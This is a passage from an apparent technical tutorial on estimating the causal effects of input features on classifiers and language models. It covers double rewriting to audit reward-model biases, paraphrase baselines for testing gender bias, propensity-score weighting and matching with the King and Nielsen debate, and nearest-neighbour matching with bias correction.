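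*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) finds extrapolation errors in all the non-trivial importance measures and proposes three replacements that reduce or eliminate them. One is a restricted version of accumulated local effects, a plot made by moving a feature only a short distance at a time and adding up the resulting changes in the prediction.

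### Rewriting a text

Suppose the bank asked applicants for a letter instead of a form. The degree would then be a concept expressed in the text, and the analyst would change it by having a language model rewrite each letter. Each rewritten letter is a *counterfactual text*.

The analyst has to tell the language model which concepts to hold fixed. Gat and colleagues derive this list from a causal graph of the concepts. The instructions specify the concept to change, its old and new values, and all the confounders to keep as they are. They can also list concepts that may change with it, such as mediators and *colliders* (consequences of both the treatment feature and the outcome). To estimate the direct effect, the analyst moves the mediators to the list of concepts to hold fixed.

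In the loan letter, one line of the instructions determines which effect is estimated. "Add a degree and leave the applicant's employment as it is" gives the direct effect. If degrees lead to jobs, "Add a degree and change whatever would be different as a result" aims at the total effect. With the second instruction, the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the language model guesses what job a graduate would have.

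Gat and colleagues use the example of a short restaurant review that praises the lobster and decor but calls the waiter rude. To change the service from negative to positive, the rewrite makes the waiter friendly and leaves the lobster and decor unchanged. A version that removed the mention of decor and kept the rude waiter would be a counterfactual for ambiance, and using it here would attribute the effect of ambiance to service.

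### Rewriting twice

Language models do not follow such instructions perfectly. They correct spelling, tidy the formatting and smooth the style even when told to change nothing else. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) studied this problem while measuring how much *reward models* respond to attributes such as length or sentiment. Reward models score a chatbot's answers, and those scores guide its training.

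Their remedy is to rewrite each text twice, first to change the attribute and then to change it back, and to compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. In one example, the attribute is whether the text starts with a vowel, which should not matter to the reward model. The original is a film review that starts with a vowel and is full of typos.

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Reward |
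|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score considerably. Comparing the two rewrites gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. The results differ because the language model corrected the typos in the first pass, so neither text in the second comparison has them.

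The general argument needs a little algebra. Suppose the reward is the sum of two parts,

R = a(W, Z) + b(ξ)

where W is the attribute under study, Z is everything that rewriting leaves alone, such as the topic, and ξ is everything that rewriting may disturb, such as spelling. Write ξ₀ for the state of the original, ξ₁ for that of the first rewrite and ξ₂ for that of the second. For a text that has the attribute, the two comparisons are

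one rewrite: a(1, Z) − a(0, Z) + b(ξ₀) − b(ξ₁)

two rewrites: a(1, Z) − a(0, Z) + b(ξ₂) − b(ξ₁)

In the first line, b(ξ₀) − b(ξ₁) is the reward for an untidy original minus the reward for a tidy rewrite, and averaging over more texts does not remove it. In the second line, both terms come from rewrites. If the language model disturbs texts in the same way in both directions, the difference averages out to zero, though it need not be zero for any single text. The disturbance does not have to be an improvement. In another example, the language model turned "my girlfriend" into "an ex-girlfriend" to get a vowel at the start, and the second rewrite made it "my ex-girlfriend". The comparison is still fair because the meaning changed in both rewrites.

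Two things can prevent the cancellation. The language model may treat the two directions differently, for example by adding bullet points whenever it lengthens an answer and removing them whenever it shortens one. The second comparison would then include the effect of bullet points. Or the reward may not be a sum of two separate parts. Suppose a friendly tone adds 3 points to a tidy text but only 1 point to a text full of typos. Since both rewrites are tidy, rewriting twice gives an estimate of 3 even for originals full of typos, where the true effect is 1.

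The method also fails when the attribute does not apply to the text. Reber and colleagues describe a neutral question about folding clothes that was labeled negative in their data. The language model rewrote it as positive and then as negative again, and the final version asked whether the clothes were "annoyingly the same size". The effect of changing that version to the positive one has little to do with the original question. Reber and colleagues read samples to look for such cases and used only datasets in which the attribute applied to every text.

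To test the method, Reber and colleagues added growing numbers of typos only to film reviews that started with a vowel. As the typos increased, both a simple comparison of average rewards and a single rewrite made starting with a vowel look worse, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero. They then gave a sentiment classifier sets of reviews in which long reviews were increasingly likely to be positive. The simple comparison showed a large effect of length. Both rewrite methods showed a small effect, but the estimate from a single rewrite drifted away from zero as the correlation grew, while the estimate from two rewrites did not drift. Both tests rely on the reasonable but unmeasured assumption that the first letter and the length made no difference.

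On several leading reward models, simple comparisons gave much larger effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than rewriting twice did, and smaller effects of sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known preference of reward models for long answers may be largely an artefact of how people measured it. The developers of one of the models had tried to correct several biases of an earlier one, including length bias. By the new estimates, the later model had improved less than it seemed to, and it may have started to penalise complexity. The method is cheap, at about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

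### How much does any edit change?

Rewriting twice removes changes that an editor makes by habit, but it does not show how much of the change in a model's output comes from new wording of any kind. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender should not affect the diagnosis. Swapping gendered words, such as "he" for "she" and "male" for "female", changed an 8-billion-parameter language model's answers to 14.9% of the questions. Paraphrasing a sentence in each question while keeping the gender the same changed 14.1% of its answers. The difference, about seven questions, is not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

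Yang and colleagues explain this by treating every edit of a text as a *compound treatment*. A gender swap changes the patient's gender, but also the words, their frequency in the model's training data and the rhythm of the sentence. There are many ways to write that a patient is a woman, and a model may react to each differently. This violates consistency, for the same reason as with the tone of a review. The effect of gender on the answer then has no single value, and the experiment measures the effect of one set of words.

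An analyst can respond by specifying the edit more narrowly or by trying many wordings to see if the effect is stable. Yang and colleagues chose to compare the edit with a harmless one of the same size. They call the harmless edits a *baseline*. For each original text pᵢ they make a targeted edit pᵢ′ and a paraphrase pᵢ″, and compute

Δᵢ = d(pᵢ, pᵢ′) − d(pᵢ, pᵢ″)

where d measures how far the model's output probabilities move. One choice for d is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. If P and Q are the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers before and after the edit, and M is their average, it equals

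½ Σₖ P(k) log [P(k)/M(k)] + ½ Σₖ Q(k) log [Q(k)/M(k)]

The measured difference between the output probabilities is zero when they are identical. A one-sided paired t-test checks whether the average Δᵢ is greater than zero, meaning that the targeted edit moves the output more than the paraphrase does on average. The share of changed answers is a single number for the whole dataset, so the texts are resampled many times to count how often the targeted edits fail to change more answers than the paraphrases do.

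The paraphrase has to change about as many words as the edit it is compared with. If it changes too few, almost any edit will look important. On one question about medical care, a model changed 6% of its answers when paraphrases altered 5% of the text, and 14% when they altered 60%. Yang and colleagues therefore told a language model what share of each text to change and had it try up to 50 times to get within half a percentage point of that target.

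A re-examination of MedPerturb used this test. MedPerturb had found language models to be more sensitive than human experts to a patient's gender and style of writing. For each of 100 patient descriptions, a model decided whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should see a doctor, and whether they needed resources such as lab tests. The edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, made the writing more hesitant, or made it more colourful. Four edits, three questions, five measures and two models gave 120 tests, of which only 5 were significant after correction for the number of tests. All 5 were for colourful writing with the smaller model, so none of the tests of gender edits was significant.

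Random variation in the models' answers does not explain this. Yang and colleagues compared the edits with the variation between repeated answers to the same text, and 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model stood out. When they compared the edits with the paraphrases instead, 12 of those 14 no longer stood out.

The result is weaker evidence against bias than it may seem. The test used only one hundred descriptions, and correcting for multiple tests makes small effects harder to detect. Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning, which would make the baseline too high. On the medical exam questions, a larger model with 70 billion parameters did change more answers after gender swaps than after paraphrases (7.4% against 6.0%, p = 0.04). And even if both kinds of edit change equally many answers, paraphrases might shift them at random while gender swaps shift them all in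 one direction.

A third dataset shows that this can happen. Yang and colleagues took 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses, half of them of men and half of women, and asked a model which profession each person had. They swapped the gender in each one and fitted

Δᵢ = β·dᵢ + εᵢ

This time Δᵢ is the change in the log-odds of "professor" compared with the paraphrased version, and dᵢ is +1 for a swap from male to female and −1 for the reverse. The coefficient β was about −0.5 for both models tested, far beyond what chance could explain, which means that swapping a biography from male to female cut the odds of "professor" by about 40%. Yet for the larger model, the share of changed answers was only 0.7 percentage points higher than with paraphrases, because the model usually gave one profession such a high probability that a shift of this size didn't change its answer.

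The regression detects a small bias because it uses the sign of each change. Random reactions to wording are as likely to be positive as negative, so they largely cancel in the regression, whereas they add up in a count of changed answers. Swapping in both directions also removes any effect that all swaps share. If every swap raised the log-odds by the same amount c, the changes would be β + c for swaps to female and −β + c for swaps to male. Half the difference between them is β, because c cancels. Comparing two rewrites relies on the same idea.

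Yang and colleagues checked that their test was neither too strict nor too lenient. When they swapped the patient's gender and asked the model whether the patient was male, it changed 87% of its answers, and all five measures detected the change. When they made the patient a year older and asked the same question, four of the five measures showed no significant effect in the smaller model, and the fifth was barely significant. The more sensitive measures require the model's probabilities for each answer, which the providers of many commercial models do not disclose.

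The average signed change is still the right estimate for the kind of effect defined at the start of this section. A paraphrase that alters the input by the same amount shows how much of that change any rewording would have produced. Without such a comparison, a raw count of changed answers is very weak evidence of an effect.

### Changing an image by degrees

An analyst can edit photographs in a similar way. In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler use an image-editing model that follows written instructions such as "make the fur darker". They gradually increase a setting that controls how strongly the model follows the instruction, which produces a series of pictures from the original to a fully altered version. They then run the classifier on each picture.

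To sum up a series in one number, they average the size of the change in output from step to step, ignoring its sign:

(1/m) Σₓ |∇ₓF(Iₓ)|

Here Iₓ is the picture at step x, F is the classifier's output, m is the number of steps and ∇ₓ is the slope of the output at step x, which Penzel and Denzler estimate from neighbouring pictures. Comparing only the first and last pictures could miss an effect. In their example, a young person's brown hair turns grey and then white. A classifier may raise its estimate of the person's age as the hair turns grey, then lower it again when the hair is completely white, since some young people bleach their hair.

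Because the score ignores signs, an output that varies randomly also scores high. Penzel and Denzler therefore shuffle the outputs among the steps 10,000 times and check whether the shuffled orders rarely score as high as the true order.

"Estimating the Causal Effect of Input Features on a Black-Box Classifier by Intervention and Matching" tests the method on three networks that distinguish cats from dogs. One was trained on ordinary photographs, one only on dark cats and light dogs, and one only on light cats and dark dogs. When the fur of a light-coloured dog was darkened, both biased networks changed their answers, while the ordinary network still answered "dog". The effect scores for this picture differed little, at 0.0110 and 0.0109 for the biased networks and 0.0099 for the ordinary one. Across all the test pictures of dark cats, they differed more, at 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased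 networks and 0.0015 for the ordinary one. Darkening the background had a far smaller effect on all three networks, but it was still statistically significant, so significance alone is a poor guide to how much a property matters.

Penzel and Denzler also tested whether their score could predict which pictures a network would classify differently after the edit. For the two biased networks, it was right 84% and 82% of the time. The best of six methods that highlight important regions of a picture reached 68% and 67%. The comparison favours their score somewhat, since the other methods were not designed to measure the effect of a named property and had to be adapted to the task.

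In a widely used collection of skin images, coloured patches appear next to harmless moles, so a classifier can learn to treat a patch as a sign that a mole is harmless. Penzel and Denzler blended such patches into pictures of melanoma, a skin cancer, and gradually made the patches more visible. A network trained on pictures with patches scored 0.0053 and ended up classifying the cancers as harmless. The same type of network scored 0.0006 when trained on pictures without patches.

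Blending in a patch leaves the rest of the picture unchanged, but an editing model may blur the background or alter the animal's face as it darkens the fur. These side effects would grow with the strength of the edit, so the output would change in a regular way, and all of that change would be counted in the shuffling test as an effect of fur colour. Penzel and Denzler recommend looking through the edited pictures and show cases in which the edit failed. They have no equivalent of the paraphrase, which is an edit of the same strength that should make no difference, although the darkened background comes close.

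Sometimes researchers can change the object itself. Penzel and Denzler put a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus on a turntable and photographed them from all sides. CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture fits a description, gave the right animal its highest scores in photographs taken from the side and its lowest in those taken from the front or back.

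## Estimating effects from logged predictions with propensity scores

With only logged predictions, an analyst has to compare applicants who have degrees with applicants who don't. Propensity scores can make the two groups comparable. The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose the treatment feature and the covariates. For a direct effect, the covariates are all the classifier's other inputs.
2. Model the probability of the treatment feature from the covariates.
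3. Match instances that have similar probabilities, or weight all the instances so that both groups have the same mix of covariates.
4. Check that the covariates now have similar distributions in the two groups. If they don't, return to step 2.
5. Compare the average outputs of the two groups, and estimate how much the difference would vary from sample to sample.

The classifier's outputs play no part until step 5. This keeps the analyst from adjusting the groups until the answer looks right.

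In the loan example, the treatment feature is the degree and the only covariate is the job. A logistic regression gives

e(J) = 1 / (1 + exp(1.39 − 2.77·J))

which is 0.8 for applicants with a stable job and 0.2 for the others. *Inverse probability weighting* then gives each applicant a weight of 1 divided by the probability of the degree status she actually has. That is 1/e for applicants with a degree and 1/(1 − e) for those without.

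| Applicants | Degree | Stable job | Probability of their degree status | Weight | Weighted number | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 50 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 5 | 50 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 50 | 0.7 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 50 | 0.2 |

After weighting, half of each group has a stable job. The weighted averages are

with a degree: (50 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.3) / 100 = 0.55

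without a degree: (50 × 0.7 + 50 × 0.2) / 100 = 0.45

and the difference is 0.10, the true direct effect. The price is that a few unusual applicants count for a lot. The ten degree holders without a stable job carry half the weight of their group.

### Checking balance

A common measure of balance is the *standardised mean difference*, which divides the gap between the two groups' averages on a covariate by the covariate's typical spread:

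d = (x̄₁ − x̄₀) / √[(s₁² + s₀²) / 2]

Here x̄₁ and x̄₀ are the averages with and without the treatment feature, and s₁² and s₀² are the corresponding variances. *Propensity Score Matching* (Wan, 2025) describes a rule of thumb under which a covariate is balanced if d is between −0.1 and 0.1. For the job column, d is about 1.5 before weighting and 0 afterwards.

If the analyst had left the job out of the propensity model, every applicant would have a score of 0.5 and a weight of 2, and the estimate would be 0.40, the same as the raw gap. The balance check would reveal the mistake, because d for the job column would still be 1.5. If the bank had never recorded the job, the analyst could not check its balance.

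Matching can produce the same error. The simplest version pairs each degree holder with a different applicant without a degree. Since there are 50 of each, everyone gets a partner. But only ten applicants have a job and no degree, so 30 of the 40 degree holders with jobs are paired with applicants who have no job. The average difference over the 50 pairs is again 0.40.

To prevent this, analysts set a *caliper*, the maximum allowed difference between the scores in a pair. Wan cites research in which a caliper of 0.2 standard deviations of the log-odds of the propensity score removed over 90% of the bias from confounding. In the loan example, this caliper allows only pairs with the same job status. Twenty pairs remain, and their average difference is 0.10.

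The caliper has also changed the population by leaving most of the degree holders with jobs unmatched. Under the alternative rule 0.2 + 0.5·J + 0.2·D·J, the average effect among all degree holders is 0.16, but the 20 pairs give 0.10. Letting several degree holders share a partner keeps all 50 of them and gives 0.16. Analysts can also group instances into bands of similar scores or put the score into a regression. *An Introductory Tutorial on Propensity Score Matching in RStudio* lists both options alongside weighting.

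### Uncertainty

An analyst can *bootstrap* an estimate to see how much it depends on the sample, by drawing many new samples from the log, with replacement, and repeating the whole procedure on each one. Under the bank's actual rule, practically every sample of 100 would give exactly 0.10, because the classifier's output has no noise and the effect is the same for everybody. Under the alternative rule, the estimate would be 0.2 times the share of applicants with a stable job. That share varies by about five percentage points between samples of 100, so the standard error would be about 0.01.

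Data on people are much noisier. Jann (2017), in *Why Propensity Scores Should Be Used for Matching*, compared the hourly wages of 457 union members and 1,396 other workers in a US survey. The raw gap was $1.43. Matching on propensity scores reduced it to $0.39, while two ways of matching directly on the covariates gave $0.61 and $0.72. The bootstrap interval for the $0.61 estimate ran from $0.12 to $1.09, so the choice of method mattered less than chance variation in the sample.

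### Why one score suffices for an average

Take all the instances with a propensity score of p. Whatever their covariates, each has the same probability p of having the treatment feature:

P(D = 1 | X = x) = p for every x with e(x) = p

Among instances with the same propensity score p, the covariates don't help predict which ones have the treatment feature. Rosenbaum and Rubin proved that the instances with the feature and those without it therefore have the same mix of covariates, apart from chance. If there are no hidden confounders, the difference between the two groups' average outputs is the average effect at that value of p, and averaging over all values of p gives the average effect in the population.

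A *balancing score* is any summary of the covariates that contains enough information to calculate the propensity score. Clivio, Falck and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Score Matching for High-Dimensional Causal Inference*, order balancing scores from the most detailed, the full list of covariates, to the least detailed, the propensity score itself. Because the propensity score keeps only the information needed to balance the groups, two instances with the same score can be very different.

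The loan table has only one covariate and cannot show this. Suppose, then, that the application form also asks whether the applicant's parents have degrees, and that the classifier ignores the answer. Consider 40 other applicants, all with a propensity of 0.5. Twenty have a stable job but no graduate parents, and 20 have graduate parents but no stable job. Half of each 20 have a degree. If the analyst matches them on the propensity score, four kinds of pair are equally likely:

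| Degree holder | Partner without a degree | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable job (0.8) | Stable job (0.7) | 0.10 |
| Stable job (0.8) | No stable job (0.2) | 0.60 |
| No stable job (0.3) | Stable job (0.7) | −0.40 |
| No stable job (0.3) | No stable job (0.2) | 0.10 |

The average effect of 0.10 is correct, but the estimated effect of a degree for an individual applicant could be 0.60 or −0.40. This is because the propensity score describes how likely she was to have a degree, and the classifier may respond to quite different features.

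Clivio and colleagues propose training a neural network to predict the treatment feature, then matching instances on the values in one of its intermediate layers. If the network's final output is the true propensity, each layer is a balancing score, and the earlier layers preserve more of the differences between instances.

### The case against matching on the score

King and Nielsen (2019), in *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching*, base a general objection on such mismatched pairs. They compare two kinds of experiment. In a *fully blocked* experiment, the researcher pairs people with identical covariates and tosses a coin within each pair, so the two groups have exactly the same covariates. In a *completely randomised* experiment, the researcher tosses a coin for each person separately, so the groups are alike only on average. Matching on the covariates imitates the blocked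 experiment, while matching on the propensity score imitates the completely randomised one, which is less precise.

King and Nielsen also claim that stricter matching on the score can make the groups less alike. To get closer matches, an analyst usually discards the pairs whose scores are furthest apart. At first this removes real differences between the groups. But once all the remaining scores are nearly equal, the small gaps between them are almost unrelated to differences in the covariates, so the analyst is in effect discarding pairs at random. King and Nielsen call this the *PSM (propensity score matching) paradox*.

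Randomly discarding applicants can unbalance groups that were balanced. Suppose two applicants have a degree and two do not, and one applicant in each group has a stable job. The groups are perfectly balanced on employment, but if the analyst drops one applicant from each at random, the two who remain will differ in employment half of the time.

King and Nielsen simulated 100 datasets, each with 100 treated and 100 untreated units, two covariates and a true effect of 2. They matched units on propensity scores, discarded more and more pairs, and at each stage fitted 512 regression models to the remaining data. The disagreement between the models and the largest of their estimates, which a researcher hoping for a big effect might publish, both fell at first and then rose sharply. Both kept falling when they instead matched on Mahalanobis distance, which compares the covariates directly and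 allows for their spread and correlation.

King and Nielsen found the same problem in real data. They reanalysed a study of civic education in Kenya (3,141 survey responses) and one of foreign aid and armed conflict (2,627 yearly records of developing countries). In both, the covariates became less balanced each time they tightened the propensity score match. They found similar patterns in almost all of more than 20 unpublished datasets. Researchers rarely check for this problem. Only 6% of 230 applied articles used a procedure that repeatedly checked balance and revised the match.

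Their argument is about matching, and they say it does not necessarily apply to weighting. The weighted calculation for the loan table discards none of the 100 applicants.

### Replies to King and Nielsen

Jann responded to a draft of King and Nielsen's paper two years before it was published. He agrees that discarding data at random is harmful but blames the matching procedure they used, which throws away good matches because it pairs units one to one and never uses a unit twice. An analyst can instead compare each treated unit with every untreated unit whose score is close enough, with no reason to discard any of them.

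Jann also thinks the contrast between the two experiments is too sharp. Matching on the propensity score does block on covariates to the extent that they predict the treatment feature. In the loan table, where the job strongly predicts the degree, matching on the score is the same as matching on the job.

He concedes that results for subgroups will be wrong unless the analyst matches within each subgroup. Among the 40 applicants with equal scores, the average difference in the pairs where the degree holder has a stable job is (0.10 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.35, but the effect for these people is 0.10.

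Wan objects to how King and Nielsen measured the harm. Mismatches between units with equal propensity scores are random and go in both directions, so they cancel out over many pairs. King and Nielsen's measure adds up the distances within pairs regardless of direction, so the mismatches cannot cancel. Wan also objects to using the largest of 512 estimates as a measure of bias, because any method looks biased if the researcher picks the most extreme result. He sees no reason to keep tightening a caliper once the groups are balanced.

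The example of the four applicants partly supports both sides. After the random discarding, the difference between the two remaining applicants is 0.10, 0.60, −0.40 or 0.10, with equal probability. The average is still 0.10, so there is no bias in Wan's sense. But the analyst gets only one of these numbers, and it could be far from 0.10. King and Nielsen make this argument when they write that researchers care about the error in the dataset they have, not the average error over datasets they will never see.

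The dispute matters less for classifiers because logs often contain many thousands of predictions, and King and Nielsen accept that the problem shrinks when the matched sample is very large. Weighting avoids discarding predictions, and an analyst who decides on the final comparison before looking at the outputs cannot choose the largest of 512 estimates. But none of the replies justifies using the propensity score as a guide to a single prediction. Wan's defence, for example, depends on averaging over many pairs.

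### Treating every input as a treatment

*A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* was an early attempt to turn these methods into a general tool for explaining classifiers. Unlike an earlier causal method for neural networks, Khademi and Honavar's method does not require access to the model's internal structure. They take each feature in turn as the treatment, use all the others as covariates, and estimate the feature's average effect on the model's output. If the estimate is not statistically significant at the 5% level, they record the effect as zero.

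Most of their features are continuous, so there are no treated and untreated groups to match. The propensity score becomes a density,

r(t, x) = f(T = t | X = x)

which describes how likely the value t is for an instance with covariates x. The analyst uses weights to remove the association between the treatment feature and the covariates, and then models the output on the weighted data. Of Khademi and Honavar's six ways to find the weights, three estimate the density first, with a linear model, with boosted models or with a combination of several learning methods. The other three build the requirement of balance into the search for the weights.

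Their test used synthetic data in which a coin toss set the three relevant features either all near 1, with class label 1, or all near −1, with class label 0. The other nine features were noise. Using 1,000 samples and the network's outputs, they obtained estimates from 0.54 to 2.67 for the relevant features, with p-values below 0.01. The estimates for the irrelevant features were all between −0.19 and 0.19.

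According to the paper's summary, all six estimators found effects for the first three features only. Its results table contradicts this, because four of the estimators gave the twelfth feature, f12, an effect of −0.19 with p = 0.04, which counts as a real effect under the paper's 5% rule.

With nine independent tests of irrelevant features at the 5% level, the chance of at least one such false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. A stricter threshold that allowed for the number of tests would have removed f12 and kept the three relevant features. The network may instead have learned a slight response to f12 from chance patterns in its training data, in which case the estimate would be correct. Changing f12 and running the network again would have shown whether it had.

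When estimators disagree, Khademi and Honavar advise trusting the effects on which the estimators largely agree. In their experiment with a network that predicts the severity of Parkinson's disease, some estimates even differed in sign. But agreement is weak evidence when all the estimators use the same sample. The four that flagged f12 gave the same estimate to two decimal places.

The estimates for the relevant features have a different problem, which is that these features are always high or low together. The data therefore contain practically no instance in which the first is high and the other two are low, and weighting cannot make up for this gap. This may well be why the six estimates for the first feature differ by a factor of four.

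### The digit experiment

Khademi and Honavar also studied a network that recognises handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels. To get a shorter list of features, they trained an *autoencoder*, a second network that compresses each image into ten numbers and reconstructs the image from them. They then estimated the effect of each number on the digit the first network predicted. For the digit 3, two of the ten numbers, Z2 and Z7, had large effects.

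To check these results, they set Z2 or Z7 to zero and reconstructed the image, which no longer looked like a 3. When they kept only those two and set the other eight to zero, the image was distorted but still recognisable as a 3. They concluded that the network had classified the image as a 3 because of Z2 and Z7.

The evidence for this is how the reconstructed images look to a person, but the question was how the network responds to them. Khademi and Honavar could have run the network on those images. If its prediction had changed from 3 when Z2 was zero, and stayed at 3 when any of the other eight was zero, that would have directly supported the claim. But the network might have kept predicting 3 even for an image that a person could no longer read. Running it on a reconstruction from all ten numbers would also have given a useful baseline, because compression alone may change the prediction.

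In addition, the network's inputs were the original pixels, which contain details that the autoencoder lost in producing the ten numbers. The covariates therefore do not include every input, so the guarantee against hidden confounding of a direct effect no longer holds.

### When there is a reason to use the log

An analyst who can query the classifier has little reason to use a propensity score to estimate the direct effect of an input. Weighting gives only an average effect, and it depends on a good propensity model and on finding comparable applicants. Weighting makes sense when the analyst cannot run the classifier or queries are too expensive.

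Some questions require data on people even when the analyst can query the classifier without limit. Suppose that degrees lead to jobs and the analyst wants the total effect of a degree on the score. The analyst can't learn how many graduates would find jobs by running the classifier, but can estimate this from the log if it also records the confounders, such as family background. The analyst then models the probability of a degree from those confounders and leaves the job out, because it is a consequence of the degree. If there are no confounders, everyone's propensity is 0.5, and the same calculation that was wrong for the direct effect gives an estimate of 0.40 for the total effect.

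The same applies to an attribute that influences the inputs without being one of them, such as gender when the bank's classifier takes only salary and account balance. It also applies when the outcome is a decision by a loan officer who has seen the score, because the officer can't make a fresh decision about the same applicant.

### Words as treatments

Before Khademi and Honavar applied these methods to a model's outputs, researchers had used them to choose features for text classifiers. Paul (2017), in *Feature Selection as Causal Inference*, took each word in turn as the treatment and matched documents that contain it with documents that do not, using propensity scores based on the other words. The outcome was the document's true label, such as whether a review is positive, rather than a classifier's prediction.

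Each matched pair has one document with the word and one without. *McNemar's test* ignores the pairs whose labels agree and compares the two kinds of disagreement:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

where b is the number of pairs in which only the document with the word is positive, and c is the number in which only the other document is. If b is 40 and c is 20, χ² is 6.7 and the p-value is about 0.01. Paul kept the words that passed the test. Classifiers trained on them did better in most of his experiments, and the advantage was greatest on texts of a different kind from the training data.

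That is useful for building a classifier, but the words probably do not cause the labels. A reviewer's dislike of a film causes both the word "boring" and the low rating. A causal interpretation is much more natural when the outcome is a classifier's prediction, because the word is part of the input. An analyst could replace the labels with predictions and leave the rest of Paul's procedure unchanged. With query access, it would be simpler to delete the word and run the classifier again.

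Texts can contain thousands of different words. *Causal Feature Selection with Dimension Reduction for Interpretable Text Classification* avoids propensity scores with so many covariates, citing King and Nielsen among its reasons. It instead compresses each document into a small number of variables, such as topic shares, then pairs each document that contains the word being studied with the most similar one that does not.

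## Matching each instance to its nearest comparable instance

Pairing a document with the most similar one that lacks a word is an example of *nearest-neighbour matching*. Because it compares the covariates themselves instead of propensity scores, a close match gives a usable estimate for a single instance as well as for an average. For each instance i, the analyst

1. collects the candidates, which are the instances with the other value of the treatment feature;
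2. measures how far each candidate's covariates are from those of i;
3. takes the M nearest candidates and averages their outputs;
4. treats this average as the output i would have had with the other value, and subtracts.

For an applicant with a degree, the estimated effect is her own score minus the average score of her matches. For an applicant without one, it is the matches' average minus her own score. The mean of these differences over all applicants estimates the average effect.

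### The match discrepancy

In the loan table, applicants with and without a degree could agree exactly on employment. Numerical covariates rarely agree exactly. Suppose another bank's classifier uses the number of years an applicant has spent in her current job:

score = 0.3 + 0.1·D + 0.02·(years in job)

An applicant with no degree and 5 years in her job scores 0.40. The nearest graduate has 8 years and scores 0.56. Of the 0.16 difference, 0.10 is the direct effect of a degree and 0.06 comes from the graduate's 3 extra years.

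To separate the two parts in general, let t be the instance's own value of the treatment feature, t′ the new value, xᵢ its covariates and xⱼ those of its match. Adding and subtracting f(t′, xᵢ) gives

f(t′, xⱼ) − f(t, xᵢ) = [f(t′, xᵢ) − f(t, xᵢ)] + [f(t′, xⱼ) − f(t′, xᵢ)]

The first bracket is the direct effect and the second is the *match discrepancy*. In the example, 0.16 = (0.50 − 0.40) + (0.56 − 0.50). *Simple and Bias-Corrected Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects* (Abadie and Imbens, 2002) uses "matching discrepancy" for the gap in the covariates themselves, here three years, and calls the resulting error in the estimate "conditional bias".

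Discrepancies don't necessarily cancel out over many pairs. If graduates tend to have been in their jobs longer, applicants without a degree will tend to get matches with longer tenure than their own, and graduates will get matches with shorter tenure. Both kinds of pair then overstate the effect of a degree, because matching has removed only part of the confounding.

The discrepancy depends on an output missing from the log, the 0.50 that a graduate with 5 years would score. An analyst with query access can get this score by running the classifier once, but that run also gives the direct effect for this applicant, so the match is no longer needed. If the number of queries is limited, the analyst can measure the discrepancy for a random sample of pairs and subtract its average from the estimate for the whole log.

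Without query access, the analyst can estimate the discrepancy by regression. Abadie and Imbens fit a regression of the outcome on the covariates among the candidates, and then adjust each match's outcome for the difference in covariates:

adjusted output = Yⱼ + μ̂(xᵢ) − μ̂(xⱼ)

where μ̂ is the regression's prediction. A regression on the graduates' scores would find that each year adds 0.02. The adjusted score is then 0.56 − 0.06 = 0.50, and the estimated effect is 0.10. Even a poor regression can help, because it only has to cover the gap between the two applicants. If it put the value of a year at 0.015, the estimate would be 0.115, which is still much better than 0.16. The error is large only when the match is distant and the regression is also wrong.

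Abadie and Imbens tried this on data from a US job-training programme. In a randomised experiment, the programme had raised annual earnings by an estimated $1,800, with a 95% interval from $490 to $3,100. They replaced the experiment's control group with 2,490 people from a national household survey, who were much better off than the trainees. A raw comparison suggested that training reduced earnings by $15,200. Matching each trainee with one person on nine covariates gave an estimated gain of $2,090 without the adjustment and $2,450 with it. With 16 or more matches per trainee, the unadjusted estimates were outside the experiment's interval. The adjusted estimate stayed inside it even when every trainee was matched with all 2,490 people, although it fell to $840.

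Abadie and Imbens (2011), in *Bias-Corrected Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects*, also report simulations modelled on these data, in which the adjusted estimates did well compared with both unadjusted matching and regression alone.

### Choosing the distance

*Exact matching* accepts only candidates with identical covariates, so it leaves no discrepancy but often finds no match. *Coarsened exact matching* first groups the values, for example into five-year bands, and then accepts candidates in the same groups. This matches more applicants, but it treats 5 years and 9 years as equal, so the discrepancy can reach 0.08. Mahalanobis distance, which King and Nielsen used, always ranks the candidates but is less suited to categories such as occupation.

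When the covariates include both numbers and categories, Alvarez and Ruggieri use *Gower's distance*, which is the average of a separate distance for each covariate. For a categorical covariate, the distance is 0 if the two instances agree and 1 if they differ. For a numerical covariate, it is the difference between the two values divided by the covariate's range in the data.

This treats all covariates as equally important, although the classifier may not. Suppose the form also asks whether applicants rent or own their home, the classifier ignores the answer, and years in the job range from 0 to 30. Our applicant has 5 years and rents. Two graduates are available:

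| Graduate | Distance | Score | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years, rents | (3/30 + 0) / 2 = 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| 5 years, owns | (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Gower's distance picks the first graduate, but the second would give the right answer. A better distance would give little weight to covariates that hardly affect the output. *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024) describes an algorithm by Lenders and Calders that learns such weights from data.

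A drawback of learning the weights from the classifier's outputs is that the analyst then chooses the comparison with knowledge of those outputs. One solution is to learn the weights on half of the log and estimate the effect on the other half.

### Candidates, reuse and a maximum distance
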